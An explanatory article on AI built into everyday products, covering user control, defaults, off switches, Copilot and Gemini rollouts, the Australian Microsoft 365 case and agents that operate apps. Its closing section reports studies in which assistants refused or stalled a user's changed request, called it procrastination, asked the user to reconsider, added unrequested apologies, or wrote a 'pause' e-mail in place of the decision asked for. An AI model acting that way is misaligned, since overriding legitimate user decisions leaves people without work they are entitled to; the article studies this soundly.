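# AI built into everyday tools: user control, dependence and lock-in

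## Embedded AI and what it means to control a tool

Embedded AI is an AI component built into a device, operating system or application that the user obtained for some other purpose. Examples include the voice control in a thermostat, the text generator in a word processor and the machine-written summary above a page of search results. Many of these components belong to an assistant, which is software that takes requests in ordinary language and answers them or passes them to other software. Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google's Gemini are assistants. An assistant becomes an agent when it carries out a series of actions in apps or devices with little or no input between steps. Alexa+, the version of Alexa that Amazon began to roll out in March 2025, can also act as an agent. In Amazon's example, a customer asks it to reserve a table for lunch and tell a friend, and the software makes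 the booking and sends the text message.

Embedded AI comes with a tool the person already uses, often through an update, whereas a chatbot is something a person chooses to open. The same model can be used in both ways. Anthropic's Claude has its own chatbot website and is also one of the models behind Alexa+. Someone who dislikes the website can avoid it without losing anything else. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, objects in *From “Surprise and Delight” to “Startle and Dismay”* (2025) that companies insert AI features into familiar products, often without an easy way to turn them off. One of her examples is AI Overviews, the summaries in Google Search. Google states on its help page that users cannot turn them off. Users can hide the summaries by selecting a "Web" filter after each search, though Raicu notes that the filter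 may be under a "More" button.

### The four parts of user control

User control is the ability to direct a tool, know what it is doing, stop or refuse its actions, and replace it. An ordinary light switch gives its user nearly all of this without anyone having to think about it.

| | Ordinary wall switch | AI-controlled light |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The same movement has the same effect every time. | The user speaks or sets up a routine, and software works out which lamp to change and by how much. |
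| Know | The lamp changes only when somebody moves the switch. | The cause may be a command, a schedule, a sensor or another linked product. The user has to look for it in an app, if the app keeps a record. |
| Stop | Moving the switch back ends the matter. | The user can speak again, open the app or cut the power. A schedule may later turn the lamp back on. |
| Replace | Almost any switch from a hardware shop will fit. | New lamps must work with the assistant, and a new assistant must work with the lamps. |

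For some people, the wall switch gives less control than voice in some rows of the table. Someone who cannot get out of bed, for example, can direct a lamp by voice but not from the wall. A tool can also offer some of the four parts of control without the others. A Google user can move to another search engine in a minute, yet has no setting that turns off the AI overviews permanently.

### The path of a spoken request

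Suppose someone says "turn the heating down" to a smart speaker. Amazon's system is the example here because Amazon publishes the most detail about what happens next.

A small program on the speaker listens for the wake word, "Alexa", and does nothing else until it detects that word. The user has the most control at this step, because muting the microphone or staying silent prevents all the later ones. The speaker then sends the recording to Amazon's servers, where speech-recognition software turns it into text. Amazon can change that software at any time without changing the speaker. If the software gets a room name wrong, the outcome changes without anyone intending it, and if the connection breaks, the request fails.

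The text then goes to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, which works out what the speaker wants. Amazon's *New developer tools to build LLM-powered experiences with Alexa* (2023), an early account of this design, explains that outside companies supply plain-language descriptions of what their services can do. Alexa then picks the provider and calls it repeatedly until the task is complete, drawing on the conversation so far and on which device the user spoke to. In Alexa+, Amazon groups the functions and instructions for each type of task into what it calls "experts", and a routing system selects the model for each request. So Amazon decides which model handles the request and what instructions come with it, and the user can influence this step only by how they word the request.

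"Turn the heating down" contains no number, so someone other than the user must choose one. A user of Home Assistant, an open-source program for running home devices, asked in the forum thread *Alexa "make it cooler in here"* how to change the step, because each such request moved the thermostat by 2°F. That is one person's report, but it shows the kind of choice that is hidden from the user between the request and the device.

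Once the request has a definite meaning, Amazon's software turns it into a directive, a structured message that identifies the device and the change. According to *Alexa.ThermostatController Interface 3*, Amazon's documentation for thermostat makers, Amazon provides the model that covers phrases such as "make it cooler in here". The thermostat company receives the directive on its own servers, which Amazon calls the "device cloud", and applies its own rules. Alarm.com, a company that runs connected home devices, sets out its rules in *Smart Home Skill Interact with thermostats through Amazon Alexa*. If a thermostat has separate heating and cooling setpoints, Alarm.com treats the requested temperature as the midpoint between them. With heating set at 68 degrees and cooling at 78, a request for 75 produces setpoints of 70 and 80. If the thermostat is off, a temperature command has no effect.

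Finally, the device company's server sends the command to the thermostat, but another party may have priority even at this step. On 30 August 2022, with temperatures in Colorado above 90°F, the utility Xcel Energy locked the thermostats of 22,000 customers for hours, as Denver7 reported in *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. The customers had joined a voluntary scheme that paid them a $100 credit and $25 a year. Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022) reports that members could normally override Xcel's setting, but not in an emergency. Xcel told Denver7 that it had never used the lock before in the scheme's six years, and that an unexpected outage had coincided with heavy demand. One member said he had not known that Xcel could lock his thermostat.

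A spoken request made that afternoon could have passed through every earlier step correctly and still changed nothing. The buttons on a thermostat usually provide a manual fallback, a way to do the same task when the AI or its server is unavailable or switched off, but in Colorado the lock covered the buttons too. The scheme can be fairly defended, since a short period of discomfort for volunteers can protect the supply for everyone. But the member who spoke to Denver7 had consented to something he did not know about, so the second part of control failed as much as the third.

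### Fixed commands and interpreted intent

In *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), a post on his blog All Things Distributed, Amazon's chief technology officer Werner Vogels describes how voice assistants worked before they used language models. Developers had to anticipate the exact phrases people might use and maintain long lists of them. Users had to say "Alexa, ask", then the name of the service, then the task. The software matched what it heard against the lists to pick one of a fixed set of intents, such as "lower the temperature". Amazon loosened the required wording over the years, but requests outside the known patterns still failed.

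A language model can interpret requests without such a list. In Vogels's example, a customer mentions wanting rustic white picture frames of about 11 by 17 inches, and Alexa+ turns this into a structured product search. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) gives an example in which somebody says "It's dark", which is not a command, and the model may ask whether to turn on some lights. Home Assistant keeps its older fixed-command assistant and lets the user add a language model beside it. The two share recent commands, so after the fixed-command assistant handles "Add milk to my shopping list", the model can make sense of a bare "Add rice".

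A tool that interprets requests is easier to direct, especially for people who never learned the fixed commands, but it is less predictable. Amazon concedes that language models "often give different answers to the same questions". It considers this tolerable in some chats but unacceptable when controlling home devices, and it built extra systems to anchor Alexa+'s answers. Reviewers doubt that this has been enough. Consumer Reports judged Alexa+ much better at understanding requests, but The Verge found in December 2025 that the new assistants, though better at conversation, could not consistently operate appliances and turn on lights. Forkast, a trade publication, reached a similar verdict in 2026 after a year of use.

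These are reviewers' experiences, not controlled tests, and the older assistants had faults too. The Consumer Reports reviewer had begun moving a whole home away from the earlier Alexa because it had become unreliable. But failures now look different to the user. A fixed-command assistant that lacks a phrase typically does nothing or apologises, whereas a language model can act on a plausible but wrong reading of the request.

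### Weiser's invisible computers and Zittrain's tethered appliances

The idea that computers should work without attracting attention is much older than these products. Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre PARC, set it out in *The Computer for the 21st Century*, a 1991 article for Scientific American. He argued that people stop noticing what they have learned well enough, so they take in a street sign without being aware of reading it. Weiser wanted computers to go unnoticed in the same way, and he expected hundreds of them in every room. His precedent was the electric motor. A workshop around 1900 had a single engine, while a typical car in 1991 had twenty-two motors. Weiser wrote that a driver who paid close attention might know whenever one of them started, "but there would be no point to it."

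The comparison only partly fits embedded AI. A windscreen-wiper motor does one thing, and no company can change what it does overnight. Reading is also different, because a reader can turn back to the letters at any moment, while the owner of a lamp controlled by a rule on someone else's server cannot find out that rule by paying attention.

Weiser saw some of the danger. He warned that networked sensors in every room could "make totalitarianism up to now seem like sheerest anarchy", and he hoped that encryption, if engineers included it from the outset, would keep private data private. He also observed that nobody would ever be able to shut off everything in a room at once. He treated this as a technical problem, because operating systems of the time needed a restart when someone added hardware, and not as a worry about the person in the room. Yet in the story he wrote to illustrate his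 vision, an alarm clock senses that a woman is waking, asks "coffee?" and gets a mumbled "yes". The question is an early approval step, where a system must wait for a person's consent before it acts.

Weiser wrote little about who would run the hidden computers. Jonathan Zittrain, a scholar of internet law, made that his subject in *The Future of the Internet* (2008). He compared the Apple II with the first iPhone, launched thirty years later. Anyone could write programs for the Apple II, and Apple had little idea what people would do with it. The first iPhone ran only the software Apple put on it, and Apple could change it remotely. Zittrain called machines like the Apple II "generative" and machines like the iPhone "tethered". A tethered product continues to need its maker's servers or software to work. He did not think users were foolish to accept tethering, given the harm that viruses,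 spam and crashes had done to the open PC.

Zittrain explains the consequence in his book's chapter *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008). A toaster stays the same after purchase because the company doesn't send anyone to refit it. A tethered appliance is in effect "rented instead of owned", even if the buyer paid in full, because the maker can revise it at any moment. A court can therefore order the maker to revise it. In August 2006 a Texas court ordered the satellite-television company EchoStar to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the boxes already in customers' homes, after finding that EchoStar had infringed a patent of the recorder company TiVo. When Zittrain wrote, the order was on hold during an appeal and EchoStar had not yet disabled any boxes.

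Adam Thierer, on the blog Technology Liberation Front, replied that Zittrain had posed a false choice, since tethered appliances can exist alongside open machines and networks. Zittrain partly conceded the point in 2011, after Apple had opened the iPhone to outside programs. In an update quoted in *The Future of the Internet: Five Years Later*, he recalled that the alternatives had "seemed stark" when he drafted the book. Thierer was right that open computers would survive. Zittrain's account of tethered appliances has held up better than his forecast for the PC, because manufacturers have since tethered kitchen appliances too. Fortune (September 2025) reported that Samsung would start showing advertisements on the screens of refrigerators that cost $1,800 or more. Fortune (September 2026) later reported that Samsung customers had complained of spoiled food after an update disabled their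 AI refrigerators.

### What a group of experts expected in 2022

For *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), Janna Anderson of Elon University and Lee Rainie of the Pew Research Center asked experts whether, by 2035, the designers of AI systems would allow people to be easily in control of most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of the 540 people who responded, 56% said no and 44% said yes.

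The two sides differed largely over which systems would be profitable. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, expected that people would be able to override most automated decisions and that companies would fail to sell systems that did not improve lives. His argument depends on customers being able to reject or stop using a system. Christopher Savage, a legal and regulatory specialist, expected most systems to come from organisations with an interest in steering people's decisions.

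The percentages describe only the 540 respondents. Pew Research Center explains that the organisers emailed invitations to more than 10,000 experts and interested members of the public and encouraged them to pass the link on. People with strong views on the subject had more reason to reply. Among those who gave their details, 73% lived in North America and 75% were men. Because the organisers did not draw a random sample from a defined population, they could not estimate how far the respondents might differ from experts in general, and the 12-point gap cannot be taken as evidence of what experts in general believed. The question also combined several conditions, so a respondent could answer "no" because they expected control to exist but not to be easy.

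The respondents also made their guesses about 2035 between 29 June and 8 August 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A later Elon poll put related questions to 1,005 American adults. According to The Center Square, more than half expected AI to do more harm than good over ten years to a set of human capacities, including the sense of individual agency. That poll gives a better idea of public opinion, but it still records only expectations.

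### Losing control to a company, or to nobody

J. Nathan Matias, who leads the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, rejected the way the canvass framed the issue. He told Pew Research Center that society would be asking "which humans are in control", and whether those people understood the systems they ran and were accountable for them. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, made the same argument in Pew Research Center's *Expert essays on human agency and digital life* (2023), writing that AI systems will always work for someone other than the user. The Colorado lockout fits this description. A named company made the decision under a contract, and one of its executives defended it on local television. Customers knew whom to blame and could leave the scheme.

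In the same collection, Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future described how corporate rules, regulations and many minor choices can add up to outcomes that no person chose. Fortune (2015) published a small domestic example. Its writer had linked Philips Hue lamps to a Nest thermostat so that the lamps would go off when the house was empty. After the thermostat had been on "away" for more than a day, it began switching the lamps on and off at random, following a schedule it had generated itself. This continued after the writer came home, with nowhere to look up the cause. Neither the owner nor either company had decided that the lights should come on that evening.

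Louis Rosenberg, chief scientist of the company Unanimous AI, argues that conversational agents will make such cases harder to sort out. In a January 2026 essay, he writes that people do not know whether the user, the agent or the company behind it is steering an interaction, and that it may be a mixture. He offers this as a warning, without measurements. Who is steering still affects what a user can do. If it is a company, the user can invoke a contract, complain to a regulator or buy from a competitor. When nobody is directing the outcome, the user first needs a record of what caused it and a way to stop the whole arrangement, which usually only the companies that built the parts can provide.

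## Defaults, updates and off switches

A company can largely decide whether people use its AI, even if it forbids nothing. It can preinstall the AI, turn it on by default, assign it to a button people already press, or add it later in an update. Users can still decline each time, but unlike accepting, that takes effort.

In 2024 some PC makers replaced the right-hand Ctrl key or the menu key with a key that opens Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, according to TechRepublic's *Windows 11 Now Lets You Replace the Copilot Key* (2026). In May 2025 an update to the Copilot app added "Ask Copilot" to the right-click menu for files. Users could not stop the app from changing the menu, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 11* (2025). They could only hide the new item afterwards by editing the Registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings, or remove the app.

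### How strongly defaults affect choices

A default is the setting that applies when the user chooses nothing. To measure its effect, researchers typically have one group opt in to an option and another group opt out of it, then compare how many people in each group end up with it. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. They estimated an average effect of d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By a common conversion, this means that if half of people took an option when they had to opt in, about 77% would have it when they had to opt out.

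The studies' results varied a lot. Several found no significant effect, and two found that people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Defaults worked better in consumer choices than in environmental ones, and better when people saw the default as a recommendation or as something they already had. An AI feature that arrives in a phone update fits that description, since it is a consumer product, the maker appears to recommend it, and it is already on the phone. But the studies all predate Copilot and Gemini, so this is an inference from other kinds of choice.

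The average may also be too high. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect than studies that find none, so summaries of published work tend to overstate effects. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 200 studies of ways to influence choices, including defaults, reminders and labels, and found an average of d = 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data and found a corrected average of 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14.

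That correction is large, but it applies to all the techniques combined. Maier and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive for the group that includes defaults, and pointed out that some techniques could still work well even when the average is near zero. So 0.68 is better read as an upper estimate than a typical result, but the corrected average does not show that defaults have no effect.

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with people who used Google on desktop computers. When the researchers made participants choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. When the researchers instead changed the default from Google to Bing, many participants did not change it back, and the researchers attribute much of this to inattention. This is good evidence that a software default can keep people using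 a product when they would have chosen another.

### Four meanings of "off"

When a company tells users that they can turn an AI feature off, it may mean that they can:

- hide the button, while the function remains available elsewhere;
- disable the function, so that it does nothing until someone enables it again;
- remove the component from the device or the service;
- remove it for good, so that later updates do not bring it back.

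The control a person needs depends on why they object to the AI feature. Hiding the button is enough for someone who dislikes clutter. A doctor who must keep patient notes away from an AI service needs the function disabled, and needs to know that an update will not turn it back on.

Apple changed the default for Apple Intelligence, its set of AI functions such as rewriting text and summarising notifications, but kept the same off switch on the iPhone. When Apple Intelligence first appeared in iOS 18.1 in October 2024, users had to request it. From iOS 18.3, in January 2025, the software enabled it automatically during setup for new users and people upgrading, according to Apple's release notes. In both versions, one switch in the Settings app turned it off. Some people who had used that switch reported that a later update had turned Apple Intelligence back on. Reports conflict on whether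 iOS 27 keeps the single switch, so the iOS entries below apply only to iOS 18.

The BBC reported in *WhatsApp defends 'optional' AI tool that cannot be turned off* (2025) that WhatsApp users could not remove the button for Meta AI, an assistant added to the app by its owner, Meta. Meta called the assistant optional because nobody has to press the button.

| | Hide the button | Disable the function | Remove the component | Keep it away after updates |
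|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 (2026) | In part. A Registry edit hides "Ask Copilot", and some PCs let the user reassign the Copilot key. | Separately in individual apps. | In part. The user can uninstall the Copilot app, but AI functions in apps such as Notepad stay. | Not assured. App updates have added new Copilot buttons. |
| Microsoft 365 Personal and Family | In part. Microsoft backed down over a floating Copilot button in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. | Yes, with a setting in the apps since January 2025. | Yes, for existing subscribers who can move to a "Classic" plan. | Only while Microsoft offers the Classic plan, which it intends to end. |
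| Android (2026) | Yes. The user can select another default assistant, or none. | Usually, by disabling the Gemini app. | Depends on the phone, because users often cannot uninstall preinstalled apps. | Not assured. Google can change the app and its settings in an update. |
| iOS 18 | Mostly, by disabling the function. | Yes, with one switch. | No. It is part of the operating system. | Not assured. Some users reported that an update re-enabled it. |
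| Google Search | For one search at a time, with the "Web" filter. | No. | No. | No. The user must select the filter again. |
| WhatsApp (2025) | No. | In part. A privacy setting keeps Meta AI out of a chosen chat. | No. | No. |

Apple offered the simplest way to turn off all AI features at once, and Microsoft 365 offered the clearest way to get a version without the AI. None of the six guarantees that an ordinary user can keep the AI out permanently.

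### Copilot in Windows, from spread to partial retreat

Microsoft tested a Copilot item in the right-click menu in March 2024, shelved it while redesigning the app, and brought it back in May 2025. Windows Latest thought the item wasn't very useful, since people could already open Copilot and upload a file themselves, and concluded that Microsoft wanted more people to use Copilot. The item also reached Windows 10 because it came with an update to the Copilot app rather than a new version of Windows. In September 2025, Microsoft added four more Copilot commands to the menu for files kept in OneDrive, its online storage service. According to Tamindir's *Microsoft Copilot'u Windows 11'de Bir Yerden Daha Kaldırıyor* (2026), Microsoft later added another four for images.

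Redmondmag's *Microsoft Dials Back Copilot* (2026) reports that users complained for months about faulty updates and unwanted AI, and that many felt Microsoft was neglecting Windows itself in favour of Copilot. Pavan Davuluri, the executive in charge of Windows, replied on 20 March in Microsoft's *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026). He promised to reduce "unnecessary Copilot entry points", starting with Snipping Tool, Photos, Widgets and Notepad.

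An entry point is a button or menu item, so this promise concerned what users would see. Elsewhere in the post, Davuluri promised controls to turn off Start menu recommendations and easier settings for turning off widgets and the news feed. He also promised "transparency, choice and control" over AI but did not announce a comparable switch for Copilot.

He also promised that users could pause Windows updates for as long as they needed. This would give people more control over when Windows changes, but they would go without security fixes while updates were paused. Pausing might not keep out new AI features, because Microsoft can also deliver them through its app store, as it did with "Ask Copilot".

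The changes that followed differed from app to app. Microsoft removed the Copilot button from Photos, according to Centrum.cz's *Microsoft zahájil další fází vymetání Copilota z Windows 11*. In Notepad, it removed the Copilot logo but kept the AI functions under a new label, "Writing Tools". Clubic's *Microsoft continue de faire le tri dans Windows 11* (2026) describes the new label as more explicit, and a label that describes the function is more helpful than a brand name. But the change did not give people who wanted a plain text editor what they were after, because the new button leads to the same AI functions.

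In September 2026 Microsoft began to let users turn the Copilot key back into a Ctrl or menu key. TechRepublic notes that the option depends on the keyboard, that Microsoft is releasing it gradually, and that Copilot stays on the computer either way.

On 19 October 2026 Microsoft told administrators that it would remove all eight OneDrive commands from the right-click menu, starting in mid-November and finishing in early December. The commands include summarising a document, turning it into questions and answers, comparing files, explaining images and extracting text from them. According to TechRadar's *This is how Linux goes mainstream*, people who do not use OneDrive would never have seen them. All eight functions remain available from the OneDrive icon on the taskbar. "Ask Copilot" stays in the right-click menu, but users can remove it by uninstalling the Copilot app.

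Clubic does not see these changes as a withdrawal from AI. On 7 October, less than two weeks before the notice, Microsoft presented plans for Copilot to use information about what is on the PC and carry out actions there, with the user's permission. It is also preparing an optional Copilot in Windows search. If Microsoft keeps to those terms, users will have more control than they had with the old buttons, because they will have to agree before Copilot acts. The complaints changed what Microsoft shows people, but Microsoft still decides which AI functions Windows contains.

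### Copilot on televisions

Copilot also spread to other companies' televisions. Samsung added it to its 2025 models in August 2025. In December, owners of LG televisions found that a software update had put a Copilot icon they could not delete on the home screen. LG told The Verge that the icon was only a shortcut to Copilot in the television's web browser and that the microphone would work only with the customer's consent. It then said it would let owners delete the icon.

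LG's explanation was technically reasonable. A shortcut does nothing until somebody selects it, so little remains to disable once the owner can delete it. Users objected that they could not delete it. Owners can delete many of the apps on a television, and LG had chosen to make this one an exception. LG agreed to allow deletion within days of a widely shared complaint, whereas Windows users waited many months for a smaller concession. One likely reason is that Copilot is central to Microsoft's business and only an extra for LG.

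### Gemini in place of Google Assistant

Google went further on phones and withdrew the older product. Google Assistant, which dates from 2016, is a voice assistant for tasks such as setting timers, playing music and controlling lights. Its successor, Gemini, uses a large language model. For a time, Android users could choose between them in the settings. In early August 2026, Google e-mailed users that it was discontinuing Assistant on mobile devices. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Assistant Shutting Down On Mobile Devices On September 4* (2026) reproduces part of the message.

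Google told users by e-mail that once it removes Assistant, they will "no longer be able to use or switch back to Google Assistant" on their phone, tablet or paired devices, according to 9to5Google's *Google Assistant shutting down on Android and Wear OS in September* (2026). The removal was to begin on 4 September and take a few weeks to reach everyone. Reports have conflicted on whether people can still switch back, probably because some users still had the option after others had lost it.

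By the end of September, many phones no longer had the option to switch to Google Assistant. Li (2026), in *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android*, described the removal on 28 September as a wide rollout. On the same day, Droid Life's *I Tried to Switch to Google Assistant But It's Gone* (2026) reported that the setting was missing from a Pixel 11 Pro and linked its disappearance to an update of the Google app. Simons (2026), in *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*, could not find it on phones from Samsung, POCO and vivo. The change also affects watches, headphones and Android Auto when they work through the phone. Google's smart speakers, Google TV and cars with Google's software built in keep Assistant for now.

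Google defends the change by arguing that Gemini can do more. *The Assistant experience on mobile is upgrading to Gemini* cites free-flowing spoken conversation and a research tool, and says that Google has added the functions users most often asked for, including music, timers and actions from the lock screen. Google concedes in its comparison of the two assistants that simple requests may take longer with Gemini and that Gemini may get answers wrong.

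Those drawbacks matter most to people who used Assistant for small, frequent jobs. Many of them had set up routines, in which one phrase triggers several actions. Google explains on its help page that Gemini can start a routine by voice once the user connects Google Home, the company's app for home devices. CyberShack's *Google Gemini replaces Assistant whether you like it or not* (2026) therefore goes too far when it claims that Gemini does not support routines at all. But Google also warns on the help page that some actions do not work and that Gemini skips them. A bedtime routine might turn off the lights but leave out another step, which would be harder to notice than a complete failure.

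The switch also affects how to read Google's user figures. Google announced 1 billion monthly users of the Gemini app within days of confirming the end of Assistant. In an opinion piece, CyberShack suspects that part of the growth came from phones on which "Hey Google" now opens Gemini, though it does not measure how much. It also notes that Google did not publish figures for daily use or retention. The reasoning is sound, because once a company has changed the default, a count of users no longer shows how many people prefer the new product.

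Android users can still choose a rival assistant, although rivals do not get the same access to the phone. But they can no longer keep the tool they had.

### The Australian case over Microsoft 365

In Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel and Outlook, the default also affected the price. Microsoft added Copilot to the Australian Personal and Family plans on 31 October 2024. The yearly price rose from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan. Subscribers with automatic renewal would pay the new price from their next renewal unless they acted.

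The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national competition and consumer regulator, sued Microsoft in the Federal Court in October 2025. In *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, the ACCC alleges that Microsoft misled about 2.7 million customers with two emails and a blog post. According to the ACCC, these told customers they could either accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel. Microsoft did not mention a third option, the "Classic" plans, which kept the old features and price without Copilot. Subscribers could find these plans only by going to the account page, selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page.

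This arrangement worked against people who might have wanted the Classic plan, because someone who relied on Word but did not want Copilot had no reason to start cancelling. The ACCC argues that few people would cancel lightly, since the Office apps are essential to many and have few substitutes. It believes that many subscribers would have chosen Classic had they known about it, but the court has yet to test that claim.

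About a week after the ACCC sued, Microsoft apologised and began e-mailing roughly 3 million Australian customers about the cheaper plans (Maruccia, *Microsoft apologizes for upselling Copilot bundles, offers refunds to millions of users*). "In hindsight, we could have been clearer," the company said. It offered customers who had renewed after November 2024 a refund of the price difference if they moved to Classic.

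Microsoft is nevertheless contesting the case. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), by the Australian law firm Maddocks, sets out the defence Microsoft has filed. Microsoft admits that neither the e-mails nor the October blog post mentioned Classic. It argues that subscribers pay for software that keeps changing, so Copilot was a normal improvement and did not need separate consent. It describes Classic as a "retention offer", a plan for people about to leave that would receive no further AI features and would eventually end. It also points out that its e-mails told people how to manage or cancel their subscriptions, and that a blog post in January 2025 mentioned Classic.

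Maddocks doubts that these arguments will succeed. Australian courts consider the overall impression a message gives an ordinary consumer, and the firm thinks an ordinary reader would have concluded that there was no cheaper option. The argument about subscriptions explains why Microsoft added Copilot, but not why it left Classic out of the e-mails. This is one firm's forecast, published on 20 July 2026, before the court had ruled.

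The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its own investigation into the same question in July 2026. In the UK, annual customers paid £25 a year more for the new plan than for Classic. The CMA has made no finding, according to its *Microsoft consumer protection enforcement case*, and it notes that the Italian competition authority is also investigating. The Australian and British cases both concern what Microsoft told its customers, so even a ruling against Microsoft would not by itself stop a company from adding AI to a product and raising the price, provided it explained the alternatives.

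### The makers' case, and the option of asking first

Makers have three serious arguments for switching AI on by default. People cannot want a function they have never heard of, and few search the settings for new ones. Some people, such as those who are blind or cannot use a touchscreen, need the function on before they can change any settings. And a company spends less on testing and security fixes if it maintains one version rather than several.

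The risk that users won't discover AI features is a strong argument against leaving them off without telling anyone, but a weaker one against asking users whether they want them. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a company that required new employees to state whether they wanted to join its pension savings plan. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to opt in. Many people evidently wanted to join but had not got round to it. A question during setup could similarly bring AI features to people who want them but would not get round to turning them on, without imposing them on those who would refuse.

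Asking is easy to justify for pensions, because the decision is important and an employee makes it once. If a phone asked about every new function, its owner would soon press "yes" without reading. The maker also writes the question, and can make "yes" large and "not now" small. These are reasons to ask rarely and neutrally, perhaps with one question for all AI functions. Some web browsers already have a single setting of this kind.

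Accessibility is the best reason to have some functions on by default. If voice control is off on a new phone, the person who most needs it may be unable to turn it on. This reasoning does not apply to a button that rewrites text in Notepad. New AI features can also interfere with accessibility. Microsoft has acknowledged that the Copilot key disrupted keyboard shortcuts and screen readers, which read a display aloud to blind users.

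Maintaining several versions of a product costs money, which justifies retiring old ones at some point. Google would otherwise have to keep two assistants working on thousands of kinds of phone. But this cost doesn't justify denying people an off switch, because a company can avoid most of it by letting them disable a function in the one version it maintains. The cost also doesn't require a company to withdraw the old product before the new one can do the same jobs, as Google did with routines, or to leave a plan it still sells out of its letters to customers.

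The case for asking users before adding a new function is strongest when the function raises the price, sends personal data to a server or replaces something that already works, because users then have something to lose by doing nothing. Developers can reasonably add a button without asking if it does nothing until someone presses it and the user can delete it.

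## Assistants that act across apps and devices

On 19 November 2026 Google released a feature that lets Gemini operate the apps on a Mac. The user types "@Computer use" and describes a task, and Gemini clicks, types, opens menus and fills in forms. Google's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* gives examples such as taking weights and addresses from PDF files to complete a shipping quote. Gemini works in a background window, so the user can keep using the computer, and a preview in the chat shows each step. At launch Google offered the feature only in English and only to adults in the United States with a paid plan, according to Infobae's *Gemini de Google ya puede manejar una Mac* (2026).

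Someone who fills in a form by hand sees the result of each step before taking the next. With an agent, they give one instruction at the start and may not look again until the work is finished, which means much more can go wrong in between.

### Two ways to operate an app

An agent can operate another program by calling functions that the program's developer offers it. McCullough (2026), in *The Intelligent OS*, describes Google's version for Android, called AppFunctions. A developer labels each function so that an agent can find it and run it from a request in ordinary language. If somebody asks Gemini for pictures of their cat from Samsung Gallery, Gemini picks the matching function in that app, runs it on the phone and displays the photos. On the Mac, Gemini has similar connections to programs such as Blender, a 3D modelling tool. In July 2026 Google also announced that its agent Gemini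 Spark would accept connections through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for offering functions to AI (MacRumors, *Google Gemini Spark Comes to Mac With Local File Automation*, 2026).

An agent can also use an app's screen much as a person would. Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, sets out the process as a loop:

1. The agent's software sends the model the user's request and a picture of the screen.
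2. The model returns an action, such as a click at a certain position, with a short reason for it. A safety system may mark the action as allowed, blocked or in need of the user's confirmation.
3. If nothing blocks the action, the software carries it out.
4. The software takes a new picture of the screen and sends it to the model, which returns the next action.

In one of Google's examples, the model returns the position (450, 120) and the reason "Click the search box to type the destination." The position is on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, so on a screen 1,440 pixels wide and 900 high, the software clicks 648 pixels across and 108 down.

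An agent that calls an app's functions can't click the wrong button, because each function has a name and defined inputs. But it can do only what the developer has chosen to offer. An agent that controls the screen can use apps whose developers have done nothing to prepare for it, which McCullough presents as an advantage. But it has to work out from a picture what each control does, and a new layout or an unexpected pop-up can mislead it. Neither method helps if the agent has misunderstood what the user wanted.

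### Requests that leave room for guessing

A user who asks an agent to "tidy my Downloads folder" hasn't specified whether it may delete old files. If the user were doing the tidying, they would face that question at the first old file and know the answer. The agent has to notice that the instruction leaves the question open, then either ask the user or guess.

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on long computer tasks and includes a simulated user who can answer questions when information is missing or contradictory. The researchers found that agents often guessed instead of asking. Neither Claude Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 did well on the six tasks that called for a question. Opus 4.7 earned 52.0% of the available credit and GPT-5.5 earned 43.1%, but six tasks are too few to rank the two models.

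Sometimes an agent has clear instructions but can't tell what situation the person is in. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Combodied Agents*, give the example of an older person who misses a dose of medicine. Sending another reminder is the right response if the person forgot, but the wrong one if they have side effects or have decided to refuse the drug. Ding and colleagues use the example to argue for a different kind of agent, but they do not test one in the paper.

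An agent can reduce this guessing by using the user's past actions. For example, it can use previous orders to work out what someone means by "the usual groceries". But this record can mislead the agent when the user changes their mind.

### When the user changes direction

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes three studies of this problem. The first collected 118 public reports of assistants that drew on earlier exchanges or obstructed what the user wanted. In one report, a user asked for one last image prompt, and the assistant refused, listed the day's earlier attempts and called the request procrastination. Such reports show that people encounter the problem, but not how often.

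In the second study, six models each held a ten-round conversation with a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex. The executive then reversed course without giving a reason, for instance by asking for a letter offering Alex the job back. Across 270 such requests, the models wrote 197 letters. GPT-5.5 wrote all 45 of its letters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to write 41 of its 45, usually because it asked the user to explain or reconsider first. Five of the models also received the requests with no conversation beforehand, and they wrote all 130 letters. The refusals therefore came from the conversation rather than a general objection to the request.

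Yang found changes nobody had asked for, mostly apologies or softer wording, in 71 of the 197 letters that the models supplied. In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an e-mail telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses included that e-mail. Another 45 included no e-mail, and 36 included one that announced a pause or delay instead.

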